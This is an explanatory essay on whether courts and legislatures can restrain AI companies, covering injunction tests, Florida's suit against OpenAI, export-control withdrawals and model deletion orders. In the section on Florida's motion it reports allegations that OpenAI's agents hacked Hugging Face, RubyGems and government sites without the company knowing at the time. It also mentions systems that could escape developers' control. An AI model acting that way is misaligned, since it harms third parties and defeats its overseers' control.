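# Can courts or legislation restrain AI companies once their systems are built and deployed?

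## What would it mean to stop an AI company by law?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and software, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, the best known of these products, in November 2022. Users, advocacy groups and state governments have since sued the makers over harm they say the systems cause. By late 2026, some plaintiffs were asking judges to order a halt as well as award money.

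Stopping an AI company by law can mean at least three things. A court or government can forbid a particular company to do certain things, or force it to withdraw a particular system from use. A legislature can also try to eliminate a technology, so that nobody makes or uses it. Some of these are much harder than others, and people who disagree about whether the law can "stop AI" are often talking about different ones.

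### From a training run to a copy on a stranger's computer

A model starts with a training run, in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model can predict a huge body of text, images and code well. This usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Further training on examples and feedback turns the result into a usable assistant. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of compute (processing power), which requires data centres, electricity and money. The run therefore has an identifiable owner and location. A judge could order the owner to halt a run or not to begin one, and a legislature could forbid runs above a set amount of compute.

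Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without repeating the training. After training, an order could require the company to delete the file or forbid it from giving the file to anyone else. Deletion works only if it covers every copy, including backups and copies kept by a business partner or a thief, because any copy works as well as the original.

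Most people who use AI never handle a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs only on computers that its maker controls or rents. Because every request passes through those computers, the maker can refuse some users, filter some requests or switch the model off.

An order could also reach parties other than the maker. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When a user asks a model to send an email, the model produces only a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account sends the email. Someone can therefore halt the system by revoking the program's passwords, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. Cloud providers, email services and businesses that use the model all hold some of these controls. However, Perez points out that stopping the system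 at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. A court can order the maker to take the weights down and publish no more, but the maker cannot disable the copies on other people's machines, and their owners can copy them again. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT as a hosted service and also published two open-weight models in August 2025. An order that shut down every server OpenAI controls would end ChatGPT, but people who had saved the open-weight models could still run them.

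### Who can order what

A court acts when a private plaintiff, a state attorney general or another party brings a case. If the plaintiff wins, the court can award damages, which are money for harm already done. It can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, enforced with penalties for contempt. A temporary injunction, called a preliminary injunction in federal courts, lasts only until the case is decided. Many cases end before judgment because the company agrees to terms with the regulator or plaintiff, and those terms become binding as a consent order. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, used a consent order to make the photo-app company Everalbum delete models it had built from users' pictures.

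An agency order, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX, comes from a government body that a statute authorizes to issue it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It applies to everyone it describes, whereas an injunction binds mainly the parties to one case.

With these instruments the law can restrain an AI company to very different degrees:

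| Restraint | What happens | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Damages or penalties | The company pays, and the product can stay as it was | A court, in a private or state suit; some agencies |
| Changing a feature | The company adds, say, age checks or warnings | A court, by injunction; an agency, often by consent order; a legislature |
| Blocking a group of users | The company turns away minors, or residents of one country | A court; an agency with a suitable power; a legislature |
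| Withdrawing a model | The company switches a hosted model off for everyone | A court; an agency with a suitable power; a legislature |
| Halting new training | Existing models keep running, but the company builds no new ones | A court, if it accepts the legal theory; a legislature |
| Destroying a model | The company deletes the weights | A court; an agency, so far mostly by consent order |
| Banning the technology | Nobody within the country may make or use it | A legislature |

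The rows are only roughly in order. Halting new training is drastic for a company whose value depends on its next model, but users of the current model wouldn't notice immediately. Withdrawing a model cuts off all its users at once, while the company can continue building the replacement.

A plaintiff can seek more than one of these remedies at once. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, accusing it of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want damages, civil penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also want limits on the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A state could fail to win those limits and still win changes to ChatGPT.

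An order to block one group from using a model can also lead the company to withdraw it from everyone. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Perez recounts, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1.

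The Commerce Department used an export-control measure because it had nothing more specific to use. Perez finds no American law or order written for AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system; the states' AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose. The position abroad is only somewhat better. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that seven contain binding requirements about stopping. Anyone in the United States who wants to stop an AI system must rely on law written for other purposes, such as judges' power to grant injunctions under general law or agencies' general powers.

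How much this gap matters depends on the kind of harm. Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone usually had the practical means to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use them. With vehicles and robots, the technical means were usually missing. A database of reported incidents can't show how often AI in general goes wrong, but it does suggest that clearer legal authority would make a difference for many everyday harms.

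### Three claims about stopping AI

Public argument on the subject largely concerns three claims. The first is that legal action could force a firm like OpenAI to stop. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, acted on this claim on November 12, 2026, when it and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in September (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

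The nonprofits are asking for an order against new models, which would leave today's ChatGPT running. But parts of their complaint go further. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Two are developing AI systems that improve themselves and pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (systems that match or exceed people in every area). The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. If a judge found that a model already on the market fitted one of those descriptions, the case could extend to withdrawing it. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety.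 No court had ruled on any of this when the suit became public.

A company could almost certainly comply with an order to halt training. OpenAI has done so without a court order. Walker and Lotz reported that by late September 2026 it had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards in place. It is unclear whether a court would compel a company to halt training, and for how long.

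The second claim is that if American firms stopped, Chinese competitors would continue. President Donald Trump comes close to making this claim. ABC News describes him as a proponent of rapid AI development to keep the United States ahead of competitors like China. That policy makes much less sense without the prediction that China would continue regardless, though wanting to stay ahead is not quite the same as making that prediction.

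The third claim is that the technology is already too widespread to legislate away. Anthropic made a limited version of this argument in June when it objected to the Commerce Department's directive, arguing in part that other public models offered comparable capability. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent process. The nonprofits attribute a much broader version to the whole industry, which they say treats its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

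The first and third claims can both be true, because the first is about a company and the third is about a technology. The spread of AI therefore doesn't show that suing OpenAI was pointless, though people often argue that it does. A court can reach OpenAI's offices, officers, bank accounts and data centres, but an order against the company doesn't affect published research, rival firms or weights on private machines. If Anthropic was right about the other models, both claims were true in June 2026, when a government directive took two of the world's most capable models out of use and people could still get similar abilities elsewhere.

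The value of such a stop depends on its purpose. If a state wants ChatGPT to stop giving dangerous advice to teenagers, an order against OpenAI achieves most of that even if every other AI system carries on, though some teenagers will switch to another chatbot. If the aim is to prevent anybody from building a system that escapes human control, stopping one company at most delays that outcome, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the other developers are and whether they stop too. The second and third claims are therefore serious objections to the nonprofits' larger aim, but fairly weak ones to most of what the eight states want.

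### What a stop would cost users

OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. More than 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief of December 3, 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report. The company had also counted more than two million businesses as customers by July, CTV News reported. The weekly figure probably overstates the number of separate people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who acknowledged that people can be counted more than once if they have several accounts or use several devices without logging in. But the figure leaves out everyone who uses only a competitor's system.

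These numbers matter in court because a judge considering a temporary injunction weighs the harm the order would prevent against the harm it would cause, including harm to people outside the case. An order to switch ChatGPT off would take a working tool from students, programmers and companies that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. The June withdrawal caused this kind of harm, since the models' skill at finding software flaws and reasoning about biology made them valuable to people who defend computer networks and develop drugs. Perez notes a similar problem in chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so the law requires operators to shut down in a safe sequence.

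Wide use also helps the plaintiffs' case. If a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users seriously harmed only one in every 100,000 of them, that would be 12,000 people a week. A judge who took both points seriously would probably look for an order that removed the danger and left the rest of the service alone, such as one that changed a feature or blocked minors. A freeze on new models appeals to plaintiffs for a similar reason, because people could keep using the current models, although they would miss out on whatever the next ones could do for them.

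## When will a court order an AI company to stop?

Judges already order AI companies to stop doing things. In early 2026, one federal judge in California barred OpenAI from selling AI-powered devices under the name "io" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit*, 2026), and another barred it from using the name "cameo" for features of its video generator (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). But by early December 2026, no American court had ordered a company to stop developing models. Florida has asked for such an order, and its chances depend mostly on general rules about injunctions.

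### What a plaintiff has to prove

A plaintiff who wants a federal court to issue an injunction before trial must pass the Supreme Court's four-part test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money awarded after trial can't repair. In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off California because sonar can injure whales. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court said that a possibility was not enough, and that in any case the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to the whales.

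The requirement that harm be likely is a problem for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of disaster from the next frontier model at 5% has a very good reason to want it stopped, because the harm would be so large. But on a plain reading of *Winter*, a 5% chance doesn't make harm likely, however bad the outcome. Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by pointing to harm that is already happening, as Florida has done.

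A plaintiff who wins at trial and wants a permanent injunction must meet the test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that money is an inadequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favors an order, and that the order would not harm the public interest. MercExchange had proved that eBay infringed its patent, and the appeals court thought an injunction should follow almost automatically, but the Supreme Court disagreed. So even a plaintiff who proves that an AI company broke the law may get only damages while the product stays on the market.

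Legislatures can make these tests easier to pass. Since 2020, federal law has presumed irreparable harm when a trademark owner shows that it will probably win, which helps explain why OpenAI lost two disputes over names so early in the litigation. Elon Musk had no such presumption when he, Shivon Zilis and his company xAI asked for an order against a range of OpenAI's business activities. Musk mainly wanted to halt OpenAI's move from nonprofit to for-profit control. The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request in March 2025 (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* recounts that several commentators interested in AI safety argued the ruling was less favorable to OpenAI than the headlines suggested. The denial did not decide the case, and the judge offered Musk an early trial on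 part of it.

The same rules apply when an AI company asks for an injunction. In July 2026 xAI sought a temporary restraining order, a brief emergency injunction, against Minnesota's new ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. *xAI TRO Response* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's reply, quotes *Winter*'s statement that a preliminary injunction is "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right".

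State courts have their own versions of the test. Vermont courts issue a temporary restraining order only when "specific facts shown by affidavit" establish immediate and irreparable injury. A Vermont judge stated that rule in the case of a man who wanted to block software updates because he believed they would destroy four AI entities that he regarded as autonomous presences.

Before granting an injunction, Florida's courts require the party seeking it to show that it is substantially likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that money would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. But in *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court said that when the government sues to protect the public, judges should presume irreparable harm and disregard any alternative remedy. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act also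 allows the attorney general to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated it or is likely to.

| What the plaintiff must show | Federal court, before trial | Federal court, after trial | Florida court, before trial | Florida court, when the state enforces a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the case | Likely | Already won | Substantially likely | Substantially likely |
| Irreparable harm | Likely | Yes | Likely | Presumed |
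| Money would not be enough | Part of irreparable harm | Yes | Yes | Disregarded |
| Balance of hardships | Favors the plaintiff | Favors the plaintiff | Often weighed with the public interest | Often weighed with the public interest |
| Public interest | Favors the order | Not harmed by the order | Favors the order | Favors the order |

The state has a further advantage, because Florida's rules let a judge excuse it from posting a bond. A private plaintiff who wins a temporary injunction normally has to post one, to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. Almost no private plaintiff could afford a realistic bond for an order that froze OpenAI, which Florida says is worth over $850 billion. Groups such as Public Citizen can't count on either advantage.

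### How broad an order can be

A plaintiff who passes the test is entitled to an order, but not necessarily the one they want. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue "universal" injunctions, which protect people who are not parties to the lawsuit. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should generally go no further. If a parent sues in federal court because a chatbot harmed her son, the judge can order protections for the son, but *CASA* makes it harder to extend them to every child in the country.

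*CASA* is less of an obstacle to stopping a model than it looks. The Court gave the example of someone who sues a neighbor for playing loud music at night. The judge can help only by ordering the neighbor to turn the music down, which also benefits everyone else on the street. An AI company can block one user or add a filter for one group, so a court can easily limit those remedies to the people who sued. A training run is more like the music. If a plaintiff could prove that the run itself endangered her, no judge could halt it for her alone. *CASA* also interprets a statute about federal courts, so it does not bind a state judge in Florida.

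The First Amendment binds both courts and legislatures. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech in advance instead of penalizing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. But in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation. This is about the best precedent for restraining technical knowledge on the ground that the worst outcome would be so bad. However, the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court endorsed the reasoning.

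Courts have not settled whether any of this applies to an AI model. A company can argue that a chatbot produces text, that people have a right to receive it, and that forbidding the next model is like forbidding a newspaper to build a press. Opponents can reply that training is an industrial process and that breaking into someone's server isn't speech, even if the same program also produces text. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. OpenAI is likely to make the free speech argument anyway. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a dispute over the same defense in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University.

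An injunction must also be specific enough for the company to know what it may and may not do, because it can face penalties for disobeying. An order not to train a model with more than a stated amount of compute before a stated date would meet this requirement, but an order not to "develop unsafe AI" would be too vague.

### Locking one account

The narrowest order against OpenAI concerned a single user. In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a woman suing as Jane Doe asked the San Francisco Superior Court in April to make OpenAI cut off a man she accused of stalking her. She wanted the company to block him from his ChatGPT account and every other OpenAI product, and to make sure he had not opened new accounts. The court ordered OpenAI to keep his ChatGPT account locked.

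Doe's request was easy to grant because it concerned one person and a danger to her own safety, which damages would not repair. OpenAI lost only one user by complying, and it closes accounts all the time. Her lawsuit could still fail, because a court can grant emergency relief on limited evidence and reconsider later. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida did so in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). It had granted the estate of the wrestler Hulk Hogan a restraining order against a radio host two days after the estate asked for one, without notice to the other side, but then denied a preliminary injunction.

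The best objection to the account order is that the user lost access to a tool people use to read, write and work, although Doe's application sought relief against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and not against him. OpenAI had little reason to fight hard for one customer accused of stalking. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, partly because it cut them off from so much lawful speech. The account order is far narrower, since it covers one man and one company's products. He could still use a competitor's chatbot, which makes the order easier to defend but less useful to Doe.

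### Saving everyone's chats

An order of May 2025 affected far more people. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in New York, wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased chats within about a month of a user deleting them. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. As a result, OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted, even when those users had no connection with the lawsuit.

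OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts provided that OpenAI would store nothing. In October, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended the general duty to save new chats as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside and continue saving logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

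The publishers then sought a sample of 20 million logs with identifying details removed. In a separate challenge, OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the scale of the disclosure was wholly disproportionate to the needs of the case. It also complained that the court had called users' privacy concerns "sincere" and then minimized them. Stein rejected the objection in January 2026.

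This episode makes it hard to argue that an AI company is too big for a court to control. A single magistrate judge changed how OpenAI handled the data of hundreds of millions of people, and the company complied. However, she was using a judge's wide powers to preserve evidence, not applying *Winter*, so the publishers did not have to prove that they would probably win or that the public would benefit. ChatGPT also kept working exactly as before. The order is therefore fairly poor evidence about when a judge will make OpenAI stop selling or building something.

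### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General's Office began with a broad consumer-protection suit against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. Its *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 in Highlands County, alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. According to the state, OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot gave false answers, encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide, helped mass shooters, and got children hooked on a machine that imitates compassion.

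Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman has ten counts. The legal theories include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants damages, an injunction, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, lists more specific requests in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, including an end to collecting minors' data without parental consent and to claiming that ChatGPT is safe. It lists no request to halt new models.

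OpenAI responded to the suit by pointing to its safety work, which it acknowledged "will not bring a child back", Law360 reported in *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. It also moved the case to federal court in Fort Pierce. A defendant can do this if the plaintiff could have sued in federal court originally, which in a case brought by a state generally requires a question of federal law. Florida had tried to prevent the move by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint. It said there that it cites federal statutes, including the one on children's online privacy, only to show what counts as unfair under Florida law.

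The state asked the federal judge to return the case and called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026). Dickerson reported on September 14 in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) that the judge had sent it back. The time in federal court took up the summer but left Florida in a strong position. A Florida judge would now decide the case under Florida's rules, the presumption of irreparable harm would be available, and *CASA* would not apply.

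Two weeks later, on September 28, the state filed its motion for a temporary injunction. It asks the court to stop OpenAI from developing its "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the order would also cover Altman.

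Most of the motion is less dramatic. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida also wants the court to:

- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
- forbid it to misrepresent ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person
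- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

The evidence for the development halt is mostly about OpenAI's agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. Stan lists a breach of Hugging Face (a site where developers share models), an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and access to an Australian portal for Medicare statistics. Sutton (2026) noted in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not always know what its systems were doing at the time. The state also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. However, Walker and Lotz add that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

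Florida then cites OpenAI's own warnings to support its motion. Altman had spoken in favor of slowing AI development, and the state's lawyers called the motion a rare one that the defendants had publicly endorsed. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the lawyers wrote, alluding to Ulysses, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Attorney General Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request.

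In OpenAI's initial reply, Altman did not take up the offer. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Axios that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He said OpenAI wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by December 5, 2026.

### Would Florida pass the test?

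*Likelihood of success.* Florida's strongest claim is that OpenAI told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing otherwise. That is a standard deception claim, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Florida's case for reaching future models is much weaker. Its trade practices act covers advertising, offering and providing goods or services, and a company that trains an unreleased model in its own data center isn't obviously doing any of those. Florida's best answer is that OpenAI routinely puts its new models into ChatGPT, and that the act lets a court step in before a likely violation occurs. The act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, so Florida has to rely mainly on negligence and nuisance for the shootings and suicides.

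Public nuisance looks like a better fit for dangerous development, but a Florida precedent, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), weighs against it. Miami-Dade County wanted a court to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. An appeals court refused, holding that the manufacturers did not control the people who misused the guns and objecting to regulating firearms through the judiciary. OpenAI can cite nearly all of this reasoning. But a gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, while OpenAI hosts ChatGPT and can change it at any moment. *Penelas* fits the hacks even less well, because OpenAI's own system did the damage. The control argument therefore fails for the agents, but the objection to regulating an industry by lawsuit still applies.

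*Irreparable harm.* The presumption helps Florida a great deal, and the state would have a decent case even without it, since money can't undo a suicide or restore a child's privacy. OpenAI replies that the harm must come from what the judge is asked to stop. Harm to children from today's ChatGPT supports an order about that product. The relevant evidence for halting development is the agents' hacking, and the best-known victims of that were outside Florida.

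Florida also has to prove its facts. OpenAI can object that a news report about tens of thousands of incidents is hearsay, but it will be much harder to object to its own published accounts of what its models did, because courts generally admit a party's own statements against it. The "mast" argument is valuable mainly because these admissions make it difficult for OpenAI to tell the court that the danger is imaginary. Altman's support for a slowdown isn't consent to an injunction, since a person can sincerely want a law for everyone without wanting a judge to bind him alone.

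*The public interest and the balance of hardships.* Florida can argue that the order would leave ChatGPT running for adults and that OpenAI has shown it can withstand a pause, since it had already paused training voluntarily when the state filed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access, so it can argue that it has fixed the problem. Florida can answer that OpenAI approved those safeguards itself, while the purpose of the motion is to require independent approval.

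OpenAI's strongest argument on this factor is probably about competition. An eleven-day pause that the company controls is very different from one that lasts until a third party is satisfied, perhaps for the length of a lawsuit, while Google and Anthropic carry on. The public would lose whatever the new models could do, and might gain little safety if a rival built something equally dangerous. A judge might also ask who the third party is, what it must check, and how OpenAI would know that it had passed. As reported, the phrase "third-party approved safety guardrails" specifies none of this. The state could fix this by naming an evaluator and a standard, but the judge would then be writing something close to a licensing system for frontier AI, which is normally a legislature's job.

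The First Amendment applies to all of these orders. A halt to training would restrain speech only indirectly, but a ban on first-person language would dictate the words a chatbot may use, and a ban on use by minors would keep teenagers from an enormous amount of harmless information. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the Supreme Court held that even a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary. A judge could easily conclude that parental controls would be enough, without a complete ban on use by minors.

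If the judge grants any of the requests, they will most likely be those about children's data and misleading safety claims. Some protection for minors is plausible too. A general halt to development seems unlikely on this record, although new evidence of serious harm from an OpenAI agent, especially to people in Florida, could change that. Either side could appeal the decision immediately.

### Can a Florida judge stop work in California?

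OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and trains models in other states. A Florida court with jurisdiction over OpenAI can still, in principle, order it to do or not do something outside Florida, because an injunction binds a person or company, not a place. Florida claims jurisdiction because OpenAI does business with millions of Floridians, which should be enough for claims that ChatGPT harmed them. Jurisdiction is more doubtful for a claim about training a model that nobody in Florida has used.

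The Constitution also limits how far one state can impose its policies on the others. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) the Supreme Court said that Alabama could not punish a company to change conduct that was lawful in other states. If California allows OpenAI to train a model without outside approval, OpenAI can argue that a Florida judge may not forbid it. It can also point out that in June Florida asked for an order against its practices "in the State of Florida", so a worldwide halt goes beyond the complaint. Florida could amend the complaint, but that would not remove the constitutional problem.

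A more modest order would have much better prospects. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. By the same logic, a Florida judge could forbid OpenAI from offering any new model to Floridians until an independent evaluator had approved its safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI could keep training in Texas and offer Floridians an older model. This order would deal reasonably well with a chatbot that harms its users, but it would do nothing about an agent that breaks out of a data center in another state and attacks a computer in Florida.

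## Can a court order a trained model destroyed?

Model deletion, also called algorithmic disgorgement, requires a company to destroy a trained model, usually because the company built it from data it had no right to use. Florida's motion, as reported, would not make OpenAI delete any model it has already trained. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has obtained deletion orders against about ten companies since 2019, and a copyright statute lets judges order the destruction of infringing material. However, Wilf-Townsend (2025) found in *The Deletion Remedy* that no court had yet ruled on whether and when model deletion is appropriate.

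### Why deleting the data leaves the model intact

Once training ends, a company can erase every photo or article it used and the model will work exactly as before. An order to delete only the data is therefore a mild penalty for a company that took the data to build a model, because the company keeps the model.

The people whose data the company took may also remain exposed. Large models memorize some of their training text, and users can sometimes get them to repeat it. Wilf-Townsend notes that Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT, and that language models have revealed people's names and addresses this way. A model can also harm people who were never in its training data. If a company trains a model on unlawfully collected health records, the model may be able to predict a stranger's illness from other information, and deleting the records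 won't remove that ability.

In September 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google kept a prediction algorithm that the data had made more valuable. The FTC issued its first model deletion order two months later.

### What the FTC made companies delete

The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that told its users it would not collect identifiable information. The FTC's *Final Order* (2019) required the firm to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" that came from it "in whole or in part". Nobody contested the order. Cambridge Analytica had already filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC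 Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*.

In 2021, the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete its face recognition models while it was still in business. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about their control over face recognition and had kept the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

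In the Rite Aid case, by contrast, the FTC objected mainly to how the drugstore chain had used an AI system. The system compared camera images of shoppers' faces with a database of suspected shoplifters and produced thousands of false matches. In announcing the settlement in December 2023, the FTC alleged that employees had followed innocent customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also agreed to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had built from them. A federal judge entered the agreed order on February 26, 2024.

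| Company | What it had to delete | Deadline | How it had to confirm this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Facebook users' data and algorithms derived from it | 10 days after the order took effect | Sworn statement within 30 days |
| Everalbum | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts | 30 days after the order | Sworn statement |
| Everalbum | Numerical descriptions of faces made without consent, and models built from users' biometric data | 90 days after the order | Sworn statement |
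| Rite Aid | Images collected through the face recognition system, and algorithms developed from them | 45 days for photos and videos, according to the HIPAA Journal | Annual certification of compliance by the chief executive |

Judges have signed orders to destroy models, but only on terms the company had accepted. The models seem to have been fairly specialized tools. The FTC has not demanded deletion every time it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices, but let the company keep the models already trained on them. Its order that year against Ring, Amazon's camera company, did require deletion, "unless such deletion is technically infeasible".

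The FTC might not be able to impose the remedy on a company that contested it. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main provision the FTC uses to seek injunctions doesn't allow it to recover money for past wrongs. Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion survives this ruling, because it takes no money and prevents future use of the model. Margot Kaminski, reviewing his article in the online law journal Jotwell, suggests that the commissioners may have been developing model deletion to replace powers they were losing.

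The current FTC is less enthusiastic about ordering deletion. According to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026), Commissioner Mark Meador described data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures" at a conference on March 30, 2026. He did say that all options remained on the table. The same day, the FTC announced a privacy settlement with OkCupid and Match Group that required neither deletion nor payment. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy hadn't required deletion either.

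The FTC has also begun to undo old AI orders. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that the agency withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the Trump administration told it to review past orders that burden AI. The Rytr order banned a service and did not require model deletion, but the same review could also cover deletion orders.

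Regulators elsewhere have also ordered models destroyed. In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely users were to run short of funds. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million KakaoPay users who had not properly consented. This was again a narrow model built largely from the disputed data, and much easier for a company to give up than ChatGPT.

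### The copyright route

Under American copyright law, a court that finds infringement may order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of the unlawful copies and of the articles used to reproduce them, such as printing plates and film negatives (17 U.S.C. 503(b)). When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work.

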